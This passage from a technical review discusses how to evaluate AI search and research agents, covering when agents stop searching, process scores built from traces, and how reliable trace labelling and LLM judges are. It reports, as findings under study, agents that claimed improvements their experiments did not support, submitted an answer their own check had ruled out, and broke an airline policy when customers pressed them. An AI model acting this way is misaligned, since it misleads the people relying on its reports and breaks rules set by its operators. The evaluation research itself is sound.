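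The policy has a more basic problem with questions that need several facts. In the opera trace, the evidence reaches state 2 as soon as the agent finds the programme note, so the policy requires an answer before the agent has looked for Maren's birthplace. If we count one decision after each set of results, the flawless trace departs from the policy in one of two decisions, an error of 0.5. An agent that read the programme note and guessed "Germany" would have an error of 0. Four of SeekBench's seven datasets consist of such multi-hop questions, so the problem could seriously distort the scores.

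In *HALT*, Roh and Han (2026) use a better test for these questions. They list a claim that the agent must establish for each hop, and a small model checks whether the accumulated evidence supports every claim. Using claims taken from the datasets' annotations, they found that an agent built on Qwen2.5-7B, the model behind SeekBench's agents, stopped before it had support for every claim on 51% to 79% of questions, depending on the dataset. When they forced the agent to continue on the 511 such questions from HotpotQA until it had this support or had searched eight times, exact match rose from 16.2% to 32.3%. A smaller version of the agent tended to stop too late instead, using up its search budget on 78% to 88% of questions.

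A checklist can also show users what an agent has failed to find. *Knowing When the Evidence Is Enough* (Zhang and Sun, 2026) gives the example of a question about which of two films came out first. A judge that considers the evidence as a whole might approve pages that name both films but date only one. The paper's system, Certify, breaks the question into requirements and answers only if it finds support for each. Otherwise it abstains and names the missing fact. In tests where the researchers had deleted a needed fact from the collection, Certify identified the right gap in 87.6% of the cases they could trace. The weakness of both methods is that a person or model has to work out the requirements correctly beforehand.

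Even a perfect test of whether the evidence is sufficient wouldn't settle whether a model should answer. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) judged whether the evidence was enough to answer the whole question, and found that leading models of the time still answered correctly in 35% to 62% of cases where it wasn't. A model may know the missing fact or guess it from partial evidence. Someone who wants every claim to have a source should reject answers given on insufficient evidence, but someone who only wants the best available answer would lose many correct ones by doing so.

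### Whether agents act on their own judgments

An agent that stops searching at the wrong time may have misjudged its evidence, or it may have judged the evidence correctly but not acted on that judgment. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, tested this by replacing search results with paragraphs from unrelated questions. The models whose judgments the researchers recorded called 97% to 100% of these results useless, yet most agents kept searching. After five useless results in a row, Claude Haiku 4.5 voluntarily answered only one of 284 questions. When the researchers made it answer at that point, it got 114 right.

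The researchers then looked at what does make agents stop. For three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, each further useless result reduced the chance of answering by one or two percentage points. Telling these models that they had eight actions made them answer more often, but mostly on the last action. When the limit rose to sixteen, they waited until the sixteenth, roughly doubling their calls to a broken search tool without getting more answers right. An accuracy score wouldn't show that the models' decision to answer depended on the action limit rather than the evidence.

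Zhang and colleagues also tested Search-R1 with a search tool that never worked. It answered after one or two searches on 27% of questions and used its whole budget on 45%. At any given step, it was no more likely to answer after a long run of failures than after a short one. This supports the suspicion that Search-R1's low rate of overconfident answers comes more from reluctance to answer than from sensitivity to evidence. But the test covers only broken searches, and Search-R1 might respond better to differences between weak and strong results.

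A program forced each agent to answer after five consecutive results it had judged useless, which raised every model's success rate with the broken tool. Under SeekBench, many of these answers would count as overconfident because the agents had never found good evidence. Zhang and colleagues scored an unanswered question as wrong, so answering from memory was the sensible choice. In a medical setting, reporting that the search tool had failed might be better.

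Stronger models still have trouble knowing when to stop. Claude Sonnet 5 was the only model in the study whose unprompted stopping partly followed the evidence, and it still used up its budget on 45% of the questions where the program would have stepped in. *CAVEAT* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, acting as a shopping agent, stopped too early. In all 50 of its failed attempts on the hardest tasks, it bought an acceptable product from the first of 88 pages of results and missed the best one. The agents in that study often declared that they had searched enough, whether or not they had.

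### Answering from another agent's evidence

The evidence-swapping experiment described earlier separates searching from answering. Search-R1's largest gain, 3.5 F1 points, came when it answered from Base's traces. It couldn't search any further, so its tendency not to answer did less harm than usual.

Base scored 33.5 by itself. Search-R1 scored 37.0 when it answered from Base's evidence and 39.3 when it used its own. Having Search-R1 answer therefore closed 3.5 points of the 5.8-point gap between the two agents and left 2.3. Shao and colleagues suggest that accuracy may underestimate Base's reasoning abilities and overstate the gains from reinforcement learning, but these scores support the opposite conclusion.

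A trained agent answered better from Base's searches than Base did, which suggests that training improved the ability to answer from evidence. To show that accuracy underrates Base's reasoning, Shao and colleagues would need to have Base answer from the other agents' traces, but they report no such test.

### Knowing what is still missing

An agent can stop researching a question with a short answer once it has the necessary facts, but research on a broad topic has no such obvious end, so the agent needs some idea of how much it hasn't found. *SeekerGym* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests this by hiding the passages of a Wikipedia article or a machine-learning survey. The agent sees only the article's opening summary or the survey's abstract, and writes queries to uncover the rest. Since the researchers know the total number of passages, they can measure exactly what share the agent has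 found.

The best results were 42.5% of passages found for Wikipedia and 29.2% for the surveys. The six models were modest, such as GPT-4o-mini and gpt-oss-120b, and current frontier models might well find more. An article is also only one account of its topic, so an agent could lose marks for not thinking of a detail that the article's editors happened to include.

Kim and colleagues then gave the models partial sets of passages and asked them what share of the full set they had. Four of the six models were less accurate than if they had guessed the average share every time. All six tended to overestimate their share when they had almost none of the passages, which is when an agent most needs to keep looking.

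The researchers corrected for this with conformal prediction. They compared a model's estimates with the true shares on a set of examples, then found a margin of error wide enough to include the truth at least 90% of the time. For gpt-oss-120b, the best estimator, the margin on Wikipedia was 38 percentage points. If it estimated that it had found 60% of the passages, the true figure could be anywhere from 22% to 98%.

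Kim and colleagues propose that an agent should stop when the lower end of this range reaches a target, and they call this a usable stopping signal. But with a margin of 38 points, even an estimate of 100% guarantees only 62%, so an agent asked to find 80% of the material would never stop under this rule. The method accurately reflects how uncertain the estimates are, but the estimates need to improve a lot before the rule is practical.

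Agents sometimes search for information that doesn't exist. *DeepSearchQA* (2026), a benchmark for questions with long lists of answers, requires agents to distinguish between not having found something yet and having good reason to think it doesn't exist. According to *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026), access to search generally helps models with answerable questions but makes them worse at declining unanswerable ones. Models got better at declining when the search results included negative evidence. For example, a page stating that no record of Ilse Maren's birthplace survives would help an agent looking for it, but such pages are rare.

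## Scoring how research agents form, test and revise hypotheses

The search agents described so far look for facts that somebody has already written down, so an evaluator can usually supply an answer key. A research agent is a language model that designs experiments, runs them and draws conclusions, sometimes about a question that nobody has answered. It might look for an empirical law, or try to train a small language model in record time. An evaluator may still be able to score the result, for example by training time, but has no reference answer for the agent's conclusions.

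The case for judging the process is therefore strongest in research. Suppose an agent reports that a new setting speeds up training because it stabilises the early steps. Faster training doesn't show that this explanation is correct. A run with no progress is also ambiguous. As Shi and colleagues point out, an agent that goes hours without improvement may be methodically ruling out dead ends or trying things without a plan.

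### What logs add to an outcome score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that evaluators should study the records of an agent's runs even when an answer key exists. An agent may score well because it found the answers online, or badly because a task is broken. Its success may not carry over to real use, and it may have taken a dangerous action to reach a correct result.

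Their main example is τ-Bench Airline, a test in which agents handle requests from simulated airline customers. Using the logs, they found errors or ambiguities in 25 of the 50 tasks. When they removed these tasks, the average rate at which agents succeeded in all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. They also found that Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had about the same success rate, but customers talked GPT-4 Turbo into breaking the airline's policy about four times as often.

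The first finding improves the accuracy measure, because removing the bad questions found in the logs made the success rate more informative. The second adds useful information beyond accuracy, because a company choosing between the two models would want to know about the improper refunds.

Kirgis and colleagues argue that evaluators should care how an agent succeeds, despite the objection that "a win is a win". A benchmark is supposed to predict how an agent will behave elsewhere, and they say logs help to show whether its success would survive a small change in conditions. They accept that this claim needs testing, and ask evaluators to measure how the labels they put on logs relate to outcomes and to make sure that the log contains everything the labels depend on. Both requirements are hard to meet for research agents.

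### Turning a trace into a graph

In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) ran agents more than 25,000 times in eight scientific domains. Some domains mostly require carrying out a known workflow, such as running a molecular simulation. Others require working out something hidden, such as which ions a solution contains or how the resistors in a circuit are connected. The agents used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-OSS-120B, each with two simple scaffolds (a scaffold is the program that prompts the model and runs its tool calls).

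The researchers then had Claude Sonnet 4.5 turn a sample of 626 traces into graphs. The nodes are hypotheses (H), tests (T), pieces of evidence (E), judgments that interpret the evidence (J) and commitments to an answer that the evidence doesn't fully support (C). Links between the nodes record, for example, that a test produced some evidence or that a judgment contradicts a hypothesis. An update appears as a link from an old hypothesis to its replacement.

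Here is an invented trace in which an agent identifies a dissolved metal:

| Step | Content | Node | New links |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The metal is probably silver. | H1 | |
| 2 | Add hydrochloric acid. | T1 | H1 → T1 (tests) |
| 3 | A white solid forms. | E1 | T1 → E1 (observes), E1 → H1 (informs) |
| 4 | Measure the pH. | T2 | |
| 5 | The pH is 2. | E2 | T2 → E2 (observes) |
| 6 | Heat the mixture. | T3 | H1 → T3 (tests) |
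| 7 | The solid dissolves. | E3 | T3 → E3 (observes) |
| 8 | Silver chloride wouldn't dissolve. | J1 | E3 → J1 (informs), J1 → H1 (contradicts) |
| 9 | The metal is probably lead. | H2 | H1 → H2 (updates to) |
| 10 | Add potassium iodide. | T4 | H2 → T4 (tests) |
| 11 | A bright yellow solid forms, as it should with lead. | E4 | T4 → E4 (observes), E4 → H2 (informs) |

A program searches each graph for certain patterns. Steps 6 to 9 form a "refutation-driven belief revision", since evidence against silver led the agent to propose lead. But the trace also contains "evidence non-uptake", because no link leads from the pH reading (E2). This trace would therefore count as one that ignored evidence, even though the agent reasoned well and the pH didn't matter.

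### What the graphs contained

Ríos-García and colleagues found that agents left evidence unused in 68% of traces and a hypothesis untested in 53%. Agents never revised a hypothesis in 71% of traces, and revised one in response to a refutation in only 26%. They conclude that current agents can execute scientific workflows but don't reason scientifically, and that the knowledge these agents produce "cannot be justified by the process that generated it".

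Some of the traces show serious failures of reasoning. In one, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trying to identify a molecule and obtained a list of 20 candidates, including the correct one. It wrote that it was looking at the list, then simulated a molecule with a different chemical formula, which can't have been on it. In another, it simulated the spectrum of its proposed answer and found a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the real spectrum had three. It wrote that this ruled the molecule out, then blamed the simulation and submitted the molecule anyway. In much the same way, the auditing agent in Agolli's example raises a good objection to its own conclusion and ignores it.

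The percentages are harder to interpret than the examples. They also vary a lot by model:

| Share of traces in which the agent | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| left some evidence unused | 81% | 77% | 35% |
| left a hypothesis untested | 48% | 44% | 72% |
| revised a hypothesis after a refutation | 41% | 21% | 13% |
| left a contradiction unresolved | 23% | 24% | 8% |

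### Is unused evidence a fault?

The 68% figure is the share of traces in which the agent left at least one tool result unused. The labelling rules treat every tool result as evidence, which would include a message confirming that a file was saved. Longer traces are more likely to be counted, even if the agent is equally careful throughout. If an agent had a 5% chance of leaving any given result unused, it would leave at least one unused in 40% of traces with 10 results and in 79% of traces with 30.

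Unused evidence was most common in the workflow domains, at 82%, compared with 60% in the domains where agents must infer something hidden. Yet agents did best in the workflow domains. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for instance, completed every task that involved building a model of a catalyst's surface. In a workflow, the agent often needs to know only that a step worked before moving on, so it can safely ignore much of what its tools return. The 60% is more worrying, because a chemist identifying an unknown substance should use most of the results.

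Ríos-García and colleagues say that agents reason in the same way whatever the task demands. But agents left evidence unused less often where it mattered more (60% versus 82%).

The comparison between models gives another reason for doubt. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best overall results and tended to make the most tool calls, but it also left evidence unused most often. GPT-OSS-120B did so least often, but this may be because it often broke down before gathering much evidence. Malformed responses appeared in 41% of its traces, and it completed almost no workflow tasks with the scaffold used for the graphs.

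The 26% figure for revision is also a share of all traces, so it does not mean that agents changed their minds after only a quarter of refutations. An agent whose first hypothesis is right has nothing to revise. Suppose that evidence contradicts a hypothesis in 40 of 100 traces and that the agent revises it in 26 of them. The study's measure would be 26%, although the agent responded properly in 65% of the cases that called for revision.

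The table suggests that the true response rate may not be so low. More of Claude Sonnet 4.5's traces contained a revision after a refutation (41%) than an unresolved contradiction (23%), though one trace can contain both, so these figures don't give the response rate. The data are also in some doubt, because the text of the paper's appendix puts the revision rates for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o at 4% and 1%, while its table has 41% and 21%. The table fits the overall figure of 26% much better.

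The study did not compare the agents with people on the same tasks. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026), which shares two authors with the study, notes that untrained people also fail to look for evidence against their own ideas. A trained chemist would probably still do better than these agents, but nobody has measured by how much.

### Results from newer models

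GPT-4o dates from 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 2025, so these rates may not hold for current models. Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026) used similar labels in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* to study GPT-5.5. They asked it which crystal structures a particular simulation program favours, and why. With an ordinary planning scaffold, 83% of the agent's labelled steps were tests and none were belief updates.

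They then gave the agent a registry for its hypotheses. The agent assigns each hypothesis a probability, which it can change only by attaching evidence. It can't declare a hypothesis supported until the probability reaches 0.8. With this registry, 78% of the transitions from an evidence step led to a belief update.

The labels count a change in the registry as a belief update, so an agent with a registry was almost bound to score higher. This weakens the result as a reply to Ríos-García and colleagues, who had found that the scaffold made little difference. Takahara and Mizoguchi also had only three runs per condition and don't compare the quality of the two agents' answers. They do show that a scaffold can greatly change what an agent writes down, but an agent that records no belief updates may still be making them.

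In *Position: Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Eulig (2026) found that newer models can reject a false claim when their data contradict it. Agents using Claude Opus 4.6 had to distinguish muons from electrons by when the particles' light reached a detector. Eulig gave five of the agents a false statement about which particle produced more early light. All five tested and rejected it.

The same agents were less careful with their own claims. One that had rejected the false statement then defended its chosen measure by citing a spread of 10 to 15 nanoseconds, although its own data gave 6.73. Overall, agents gave a faulty explanation for a result that looked right in 4 of 20 runs with Claude Opus 4.6 and in 3 of 8 runs with two other frontier models. Three of these agents relied on a measure that clearly separated the particles at 10 metres (0.92 for electrons and 0.69 for muons) but not at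 25 metres (0.51 for both). They thought it showed that electrons produce the sharper burst of early light, but muons do.

These models can evidently respond to contrary evidence. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) also reports that every model it tested became more confident in a hypothesis after supporting evidence and less confident after refuting evidence. The difficulty seems to be getting an agent to apply the same scrutiny throughout a long investigation, especially to its own explanations.

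### Crediting only what the agent ran

Open-Endedness Bench, which Shi and colleagues published in October 2026, addresses some of the problems with the earlier percentages. It scores existing records instead of setting new tasks. Shi and colleagues applied it to 119 runs on 12 tasks, in which agents trained small language models to do better on a benchmark, designed computer chips or tried to speed up language model training.

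A judge model picks out the agent's statements and actions, quoting the record for each, and a program links them into a graph. Only evidence from an action the agent carried out can support or refute a statement. This central rule is meant to stop an agent from earning a high score just by sounding scientific. For example, an agent that writes "a larger batch size will help" gets no credit for the idea until it runs a relevant experiment.

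Most scores then take a simple form:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{opportunities taken}}{\text{opportunities offered}}$$

An agent has an opportunity to revise when evidence contradicts one of its research ideas. It takes that opportunity by repairing the idea or stating why it failed. Ideas that nothing has contradicted aren't counted, so an agent isn't marked down for being right the first time.

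The experiment score is the average of two such rates. In one run, the agent made 59 checks, and 33 of them changed the standing of something it had stated, for example by being the first result to support it. The agent also launched 62 experiments, and for 30 of them it read the result and reached a judgment that it didn't later withdraw. The score is therefore

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{33}{59} + \frac{30}{62}\right) \approx \frac{0.56 + 0.48}{2} = 0.52$$

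In the same run, evidence contradicted three ideas and the agent dealt with all three. That would be a perfect revision score, but the benchmark reports no score when there are fewer than five opportunities to revise. This is sensible, because an agent with a 50% chance of dealing with each contradicted idea would still deal with all three one time in eight.

However, abstaining can leave too few scores to compare models. On the language-model training tasks, only 1 of Claude Fable 5's 10 runs had enough contradicted ideas for a revision score, compared with all 12 of GPT-5.6's, so the benchmark provides little evidence about which of the two revises better.

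### False improvements and late ideas

On two of the benchmarks, Shi and colleagues could compare what agents concluded about their experiments with the logged results. This is how often an experiment really beat the run's best result so far:

| The agent's conclusion | Training speed | Chip design |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement | 16% | 29% |
| No improvement | 1% | 20% |
| None stated | 3% | 31% |

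Only 16% to 29% of claimed improvements were real. On the training-speed task, the agents' conclusions were still informative, because experiments they called improvements were far more likely to be improvements than those they called failures. On chip design, experiments the agent called improvements did no better than those it said nothing about.

Some of these claims may be less wrong than they look, because an agent might reasonably call a result an improvement if it beat the previous experiment but not the best result so far. But noise was a problem in the training-speed task, where rerunning the same configuration changed the result by more than most of the agents' modifications did. Of the 324 follow-up experiments on that task, 194 built on an improvement that wasn't real. *Agon* (2026), which describes another automated research system, reports the same habit of declaring a hypothesis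 confirmed when the results were indistinguishable from noise.

The obvious remedy is to repeat promising experiments before relying on them, but the experiment score discourages this. A check that confirms an already supported claim doesn't change the claim's standing, so it counts as a missed opportunity. An agent that repeated each apparent success could score lower than one that rushed on to the next idea.

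Shi and colleagues also looked for habits that distinguish successful runs. The length of a run made almost no difference. The best sign of success was the number of new ideas the agent first tested in the second half of the run (rank correlation 0.53). On 9 of 10 tasks, the best run included more of these late tests than the worst.

Some evidence suggests that the link between late ideas and better runs is more than a side effect of using better models or working longer. When the same model attempted a task twice, the better run had more late ideas in 11 of 16 pairs, and the correlation was still 0.36 after dividing the number of late ideas by the number of steps. On chip design, the fourth and later attempts at an idea made up 36% of experiments but brought only 10% of the total gain. However, the researchers chose to measure late ideas because this separated good runs from bad ones better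 than the other statistics they tried, so the correlation will probably be weaker on new data. It is also possible that agents have more new ideas when a run is going well.

### When the record leaves out the reasoning

Claude Opus 5's experiment score of 0.08 illustrates how much these scores depend on the record. Taken at face value, that score and the model's high evidence score would mean that one of the strongest models ran experiments almost at random but was unusually careful about its claims.

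Under the scoring rule, missing reasoning can lower the experiment score. If an agent runs 60 experiments and draws a sensible conclusion from 30 of them, half of its experiments count when all its reasoning is on record. If the record contains only five of those conclusions, the rate falls to 5/60, or 0.08, for the same work.

Missing reasoning affects the evidence score differently because that score is calculated from what the agent wrote. Unrecorded statements drop out of the calculation, so the score might stay high or the benchmark might abstain. The benchmark abstained on the evidence score for 2 of Claude Opus 5's 12 runs and on the revision score for all 12. One would expect this pattern from an incomplete record, so the 0.08 is very weak evidence that Claude Opus 5 experiments badly.

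The same problem may affect the model "personas" that Shi and colleagues describe. They report that Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 almost never state a hypothesis before testing it, while GPT-5.5 does so for 43% of its propositions. The models may work differently, or they may differ only in how much of their thinking reaches the log.

Shi and colleagues deliberately count every experiment, even when there is little written reasoning. If the benchmark abstained in those cases, an agent could avoid a bad score by never stating a prediction that might be wrong. But the rule treats an agent that keeps quiet to protect its score the same as one whose developer withholds its reasoning. Until the rule can separate the two, comparing experiment scores makes sense only between models whose records are equally complete.

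### Do process scores predict results?

Neither study establishes that its process scores predict success. Ríos-García and colleagues break their patterns down by model and domain, not by whether the run succeeded, and the results are mixed. Unused evidence was most common for the best model and in the easiest domains, but the best model also revised most often after a refutation, as one would expect if revision helps. Shi and colleagues report no correlation between task results and their scores for evidence, experiments or revision. The number of late ideas was correlated with success, but it isn't part of any of those scores.

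Research on other kinds of agents suggests that process scores contain some information. *ClawTrack* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.47 between the quality of an agent's process and its success. But an evaluator usually already knows whether the agent succeeded, so a process score is useful only if it adds information beyond that.

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value*. Small open models wrote tests for known bugs in Python software. The visible outcome was whether a test failed on the faulty code, as it should. The hidden outcome was whether it also passed once the developers' fix was in place and still failed after an unrelated change. Only 29% of the 722 tests that failed on the faulty code met the hidden standard, so there was still plenty for a process score to predict among tests with the same visible outcome.

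Language models acted as judges, reading the traces and scoring the quality of the work. The researchers measured how well success could be predicted using AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen success ranks above a randomly chosen failure. When the visible outcome and the cost of the run were already known, scores from four judges with 4 to 14 billion parameters did not clearly improve AUC. Scores from a judge with 32 billion parameters raised it by 0.050, but this gain fell to 0.020 when the researchers also included simple counts, such as the number of files the agent read and tests it ran.

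That is a small gain for having a model read every trace. A frontier model might be a much better judge, and there are more ways to go wrong in research than in writing a test. But anyone proposing a process score for research could run the same comparison on tasks with known results. If the score helped there, they would have some reason to trust it where the results are unknown.

It also matters which result the score is supposed to predict, because a measure of sound reasoning could predict one kind of success and not another. In *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?*, a small and unfinished study, Chauhan (2026) asked agents to infer altered laws of physics from data. For an altered law of drag, all five agents predicted new data well, but only one found the right law. One of the others had fitted an exponent of about 1.54, close to the true 1.6, but chose the familiar exponent of 1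 because it was simpler. For an altered law of gravity, four of five agents found the right law but only one predicted new data well, perhaps because small errors built up over several orbits.

Process scores can also help developers diagnose what to improve in a model. *Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang et al., 2026) tested seven newer models on 36 research and engineering tasks. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had similar results (0.663 and 0.652), but GPT-5.5 was better at producing changes that worked (0.958 against 0.889), while Gemini was better at keeping its gains and recovering from setbacks (0.920 against 0.858).

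A high score for keeping gains and recovering doesn't always mean good results. LongCat-2.0 had the highest score, 0.928, but ranked sixth for results. An agent that made one small improvement and then stopped would get a perfect score, because it would never lose anything.

A process score should count some faults whether or not they predict worse results. One is claiming an improvement that the experiments don't support, because other people may build on the claim even if the project succeeds. Another is training a model on the test questions. Good researchers often leave pH readings unused and hypotheses unwritten, so these should count against an agent only if evaluators can show that they lead to worse research. One way to find out whether an unused result mattered is to change it and see whether the agent's conclusion changes, as Zhang and Li do with edited data.

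## How reliable the labels on a trace are

Scores for grounding, recovery and revision are mostly counts of labels, so they depend on how well the steps in a trace are labelled. People or a language model can do this labelling, called trace annotation, by following a fixed scheme. Researchers typically split the trace into steps, write a codebook that defines the labels, try it on a sample, measure how well the annotators agree, and then have an LLM judge do most of the labelling. A choice or mistake at any stage can change an agent's score even if the agent's behaviour stays the same.

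### Where one step ends

A search agent's trace is easy to divide into steps because each search ends a piece of reasoning, but a long stretch of written reasoning has no such boundaries. According to *Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026), most researchers start a new step at every blank line. This can cut a piece of code or a derivation in half, and it works badly for models that rarely leave blank lines. A language model could divide the text by meaning, but it may place the boundaries differently each time and may alter the text. Wang, Singh and colleagues settle for splitting the text only at blank lines that follow the end of a sentence.

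These choices affect scores. In the opera trace, the agent writes, "The composer is Ilse Maren. Next I need Maren's birthplace." If this is treated as one step, the step is grounded and the trace's Reasoning Quality Index is 2/3. If each sentence is treated as its own step, the index falls to 2/4, because the second sentence is a plan with no factual claim, which SeekBench counts as ungrounded.

Steps that are too long can hide errors. *Annotrace* (Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues, 2026), which presents a program for labelling traces, shows a run in which one agent passes sub-questions to worker agents. Asked whether a man named Bill McCutcheon is an actor, one worker reasons that he is a "software engineer" and then answers "yes". An annotator who labels only the workers' replies would miss this contradiction. Checking the run's final answer would not reveal it either, because that answer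 is correct.

### Writing the codebook

To develop SeekBench, three experts independently labelled 190 traces over three rounds, starting with 12 fields. Shao and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. When a field scored below 0.5, they either dropped it as rare or ambiguous or merged it with an overlapping field, which left eight fields.

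Dropping fields with low agreement is sensible, because a label that experts can't apply consistently is of little use. But it raises the average agreement without improving anyone's judgment. Suppose eight fields have a kappa of 0.8 and four have 0.4. The average is 0.67, and dropping the four weak fields raises it to 0.8. If researchers also compute the final figure on the traces that guided their revisions, it will probably be a little too high.

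The remaining fields may also cover less of the concept. Annotators can easily agree on whether a query repeats the previous one, but they would find it much harder to agree on whether an agent was right to trust a source, which SeekBench doesn't clearly measure. A smaller gap is that the judge can classify a step as "critique and correction", but SeekBench's separate scores for types of reasoning cover only synthesis, planning and state assessment, so an agent gets no separate score for challenging its own earlier claim.

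The underlying issue is construct validity, or whether a score measures what researchers say it measures. To support it, Shao and colleagues report that annotators agreed with each other and that agents answered correctly more often when their evidence was good. The agreement shows that people can apply the labels consistently. The link with correct answers supports the evidence states, but it doesn't show that an agent with more grounded steps reasons better.

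*GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026) built its codebook of error categories from the traces instead of fixing the categories in advance. The traces came from models reasoning over supplied documents. A language model, Qwen3.5-27B, flagged more than 30,000 reasoning steps and criticised them in its own words. A program sorted these criticisms into 138 clusters, which the researchers merged into eight categories, such as contradicting a document or attaching a fact to the wrong person. The categories can include only errors that Qwen3.5-27B noticed.

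A codebook must also specify what counts as a sound inference. If someone says, "You may have cake or fruit," most people conclude that they may have cake, but standard formal logic doesn't support that step. Formal logic does support the step from "two plus two isn't five" to "if two plus two is five, a blue car is parked outside," which most people reject. Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2026) found in *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* that four reasoning models almost never rejected inferences like the one about the car. If a codebook asks only whether a step "follows," LLM judges may apply a different standard from human annotators.

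### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement is the share of steps to which two annotators give the same label. It can be high by chance, especially when one label is rare. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if both annotators assigned labels at random but kept their usual frequencies. Suppose two annotators look for faulty steps among 100, with these results:

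| | B marks the step | B doesn't mark it |
|---|---|---|
| A marks the step | 5 | 5 |
| A doesn't mark it | 5 | 85 |

They agree on 90 steps, so $p_o = 0.9$. Each marks 10% of the steps, so chance agreement is $0.1 \times 0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.82$, and

$$\kappa = \frac{0.90 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} \approx 0.44$$

Some researchers think kappa is too harsh when a label is rare, and use the prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK) instead. With two possible labels, it assumes a chance agreement of 50%:

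$$\text{PABAK} = 2p_o - 1 = 2 \times 0.9 - 1 = 0.80$$

If each annotator had marked half the steps, kappa would also have been 0.80. The two measures differ here only because faults are rare.

Whether kappa or PABAK is more useful depends on how researchers will use the labels. PABAK is just raw agreement on a different scale. Kappa better reflects that the annotators each marked ten steps but had only five in common. A developer who wanted a list of faulty steps to fix would get very different lists from A and B. But when a label is very rare, a handful of disagreements can produce a low kappa. It is best to publish the whole table so that readers can calculate either measure.

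These are some of the published figures:

| Study | Comparison | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues | Experts with each other | 0.811 |
| Shao and colleagues | GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5 with the experts | 0.693, 0.731, 0.754 |
| Pham and colleagues | Two annotators, on whether a step is faithful to the documents | 0.82 |
| Pham and colleagues | Two annotators, on the type of error | 0.75 |
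| Huang and colleagues | Two language models | 0.82 |

GPT-4.1-mini, which labelled the traces in SeekBench's main study, agreed with the experts only slightly less than they agreed with each other. That is a good result for a small model, but the agreement figures are averages over several fields, including fairly easy ones such as the type of search. They don't show how well the model labelled groundedness, on which the Reasoning Quality Index depends.

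Pham and colleagues' agreement score of 0.82 is more impressive than it looks, because their annotators labelled traces that LLM judges had disagreed about. But the annotators first decided whether each trace was suitable, which may have removed some of the hardest cases. Unfaithful steps were common, at 29% to 49% depending on the dataset, so kappa and PABAK should be close.

For the full collection of traces, Pham and colleagues report only that three LLM judges were unanimous on 79.2% of steps. When three judges split two to one, one of the three pairs agrees, so the average pair agreed on $79.2\% + 20.8\%/3 \approx 86\%$ of steps. That gives a PABAK of 0.72. Kappa would be lower if one label was much more common than the other.

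Huang and colleagues' kappa of 0.82 is based on only 22 answers. The two models gave the same label to 20 of them, and one more mismatch would have lowered kappa to about 0.73.

### Agreement without correctness

Annotators can agree closely because they follow the same questionable rule. When an agent calculates a person's age at an event from two dates, SeekBench marks the step as ungrounded, but GRACE counts valid deductions from the documents as faithful. Two teams could therefore each apply their own codebook perfectly and give this step opposite labels.

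An arbitrary rule can improve agreement between annotators without making them better at checking facts. Suppose two annotators label 50 steps with factual claims, each marks half as grounded, and they agree on 40. Their kappa is 0.60. Adding 50 plans, which the codebook tells them to mark as ungrounded, raises kappa to 0.73 because they agree on all of the plans.

LLM judges may also make the same mistakes as each other. If three judges each labelled 92.5% of steps correctly and made their mistakes independently, they would be unanimous on about 79% of steps, close to what Pham and colleagues observed. But less accurate judges could agree just as often if their mistakes tended to coincide. Two of the three judges were Qwen models, and one of those had written the criticisms on which the error categories were based. Pham and colleagues used the judges' consensus to label their training data,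 though people labelled the test set.

### How judge errors distort a score

Like the judge that looked for solution hacking, a judge of steps can both miss faults and raise false alarms. If it flags a share $s$ of faulty steps (its sensitivity) and a share $f$ of sound ones (its false-positive rate), and the true rate of faults is $p$, it reports

$$q = s\,p + f\,(1-p)$$

With a sensitivity of 85% and a false-positive rate of 10%, the results would be:

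| True rate | Faults flagged | Sound steps flagged | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.5% | 9% | 17.5% |
| 30% | 25.5% | 7% | 32.5% |

One agent makes three times as many errors as the other, but its reported error rate is less than twice as high. More than half of the better agent's flagged steps contain no error.

Researchers who know both error rates can recover the true rate:

$$p = \frac{q - f}{s - f}$$

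For the better agent, this gives (0.175 − 0.10) / 0.75 = 0.10. The correction also increases any sampling error in $q$, here by a third. With a poor judge that has a sensitivity of 60% and a false-positive rate of 30%, the correction would more than triple the error.

Wang, Singh and colleagues tested judges on solutions to competition mathematics problems in which people had marked the wrong steps. Claude Opus 4.6 found 62.5% of the wrong steps, and its published scores imply that it also flagged about 10% of the correct ones. Because of these errors, it would have reported that about 32% of the steps were wrong, when the true figure was about 42%.

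Kappa alone isn't enough to make the correction. Suppose experts mark 250 of 1,000 steps as grounded. One judge marks all 250 and 116 others, while a second marks 161 of the 250 and no others. Both judges have a kappa of 0.73 with the experts, about the same as GPT-4.1-mini in SeekBench, but the first marks 37% of steps as grounded and the second marks 16%.

Small error rates matter most when the true rate is low. Most of SeekBench's agents ground about 7% to 9% of their steps when the evidence is poor. A judge that wrongly marked 8% of ungrounded steps as grounded could produce this result even if the agents had grounded none.

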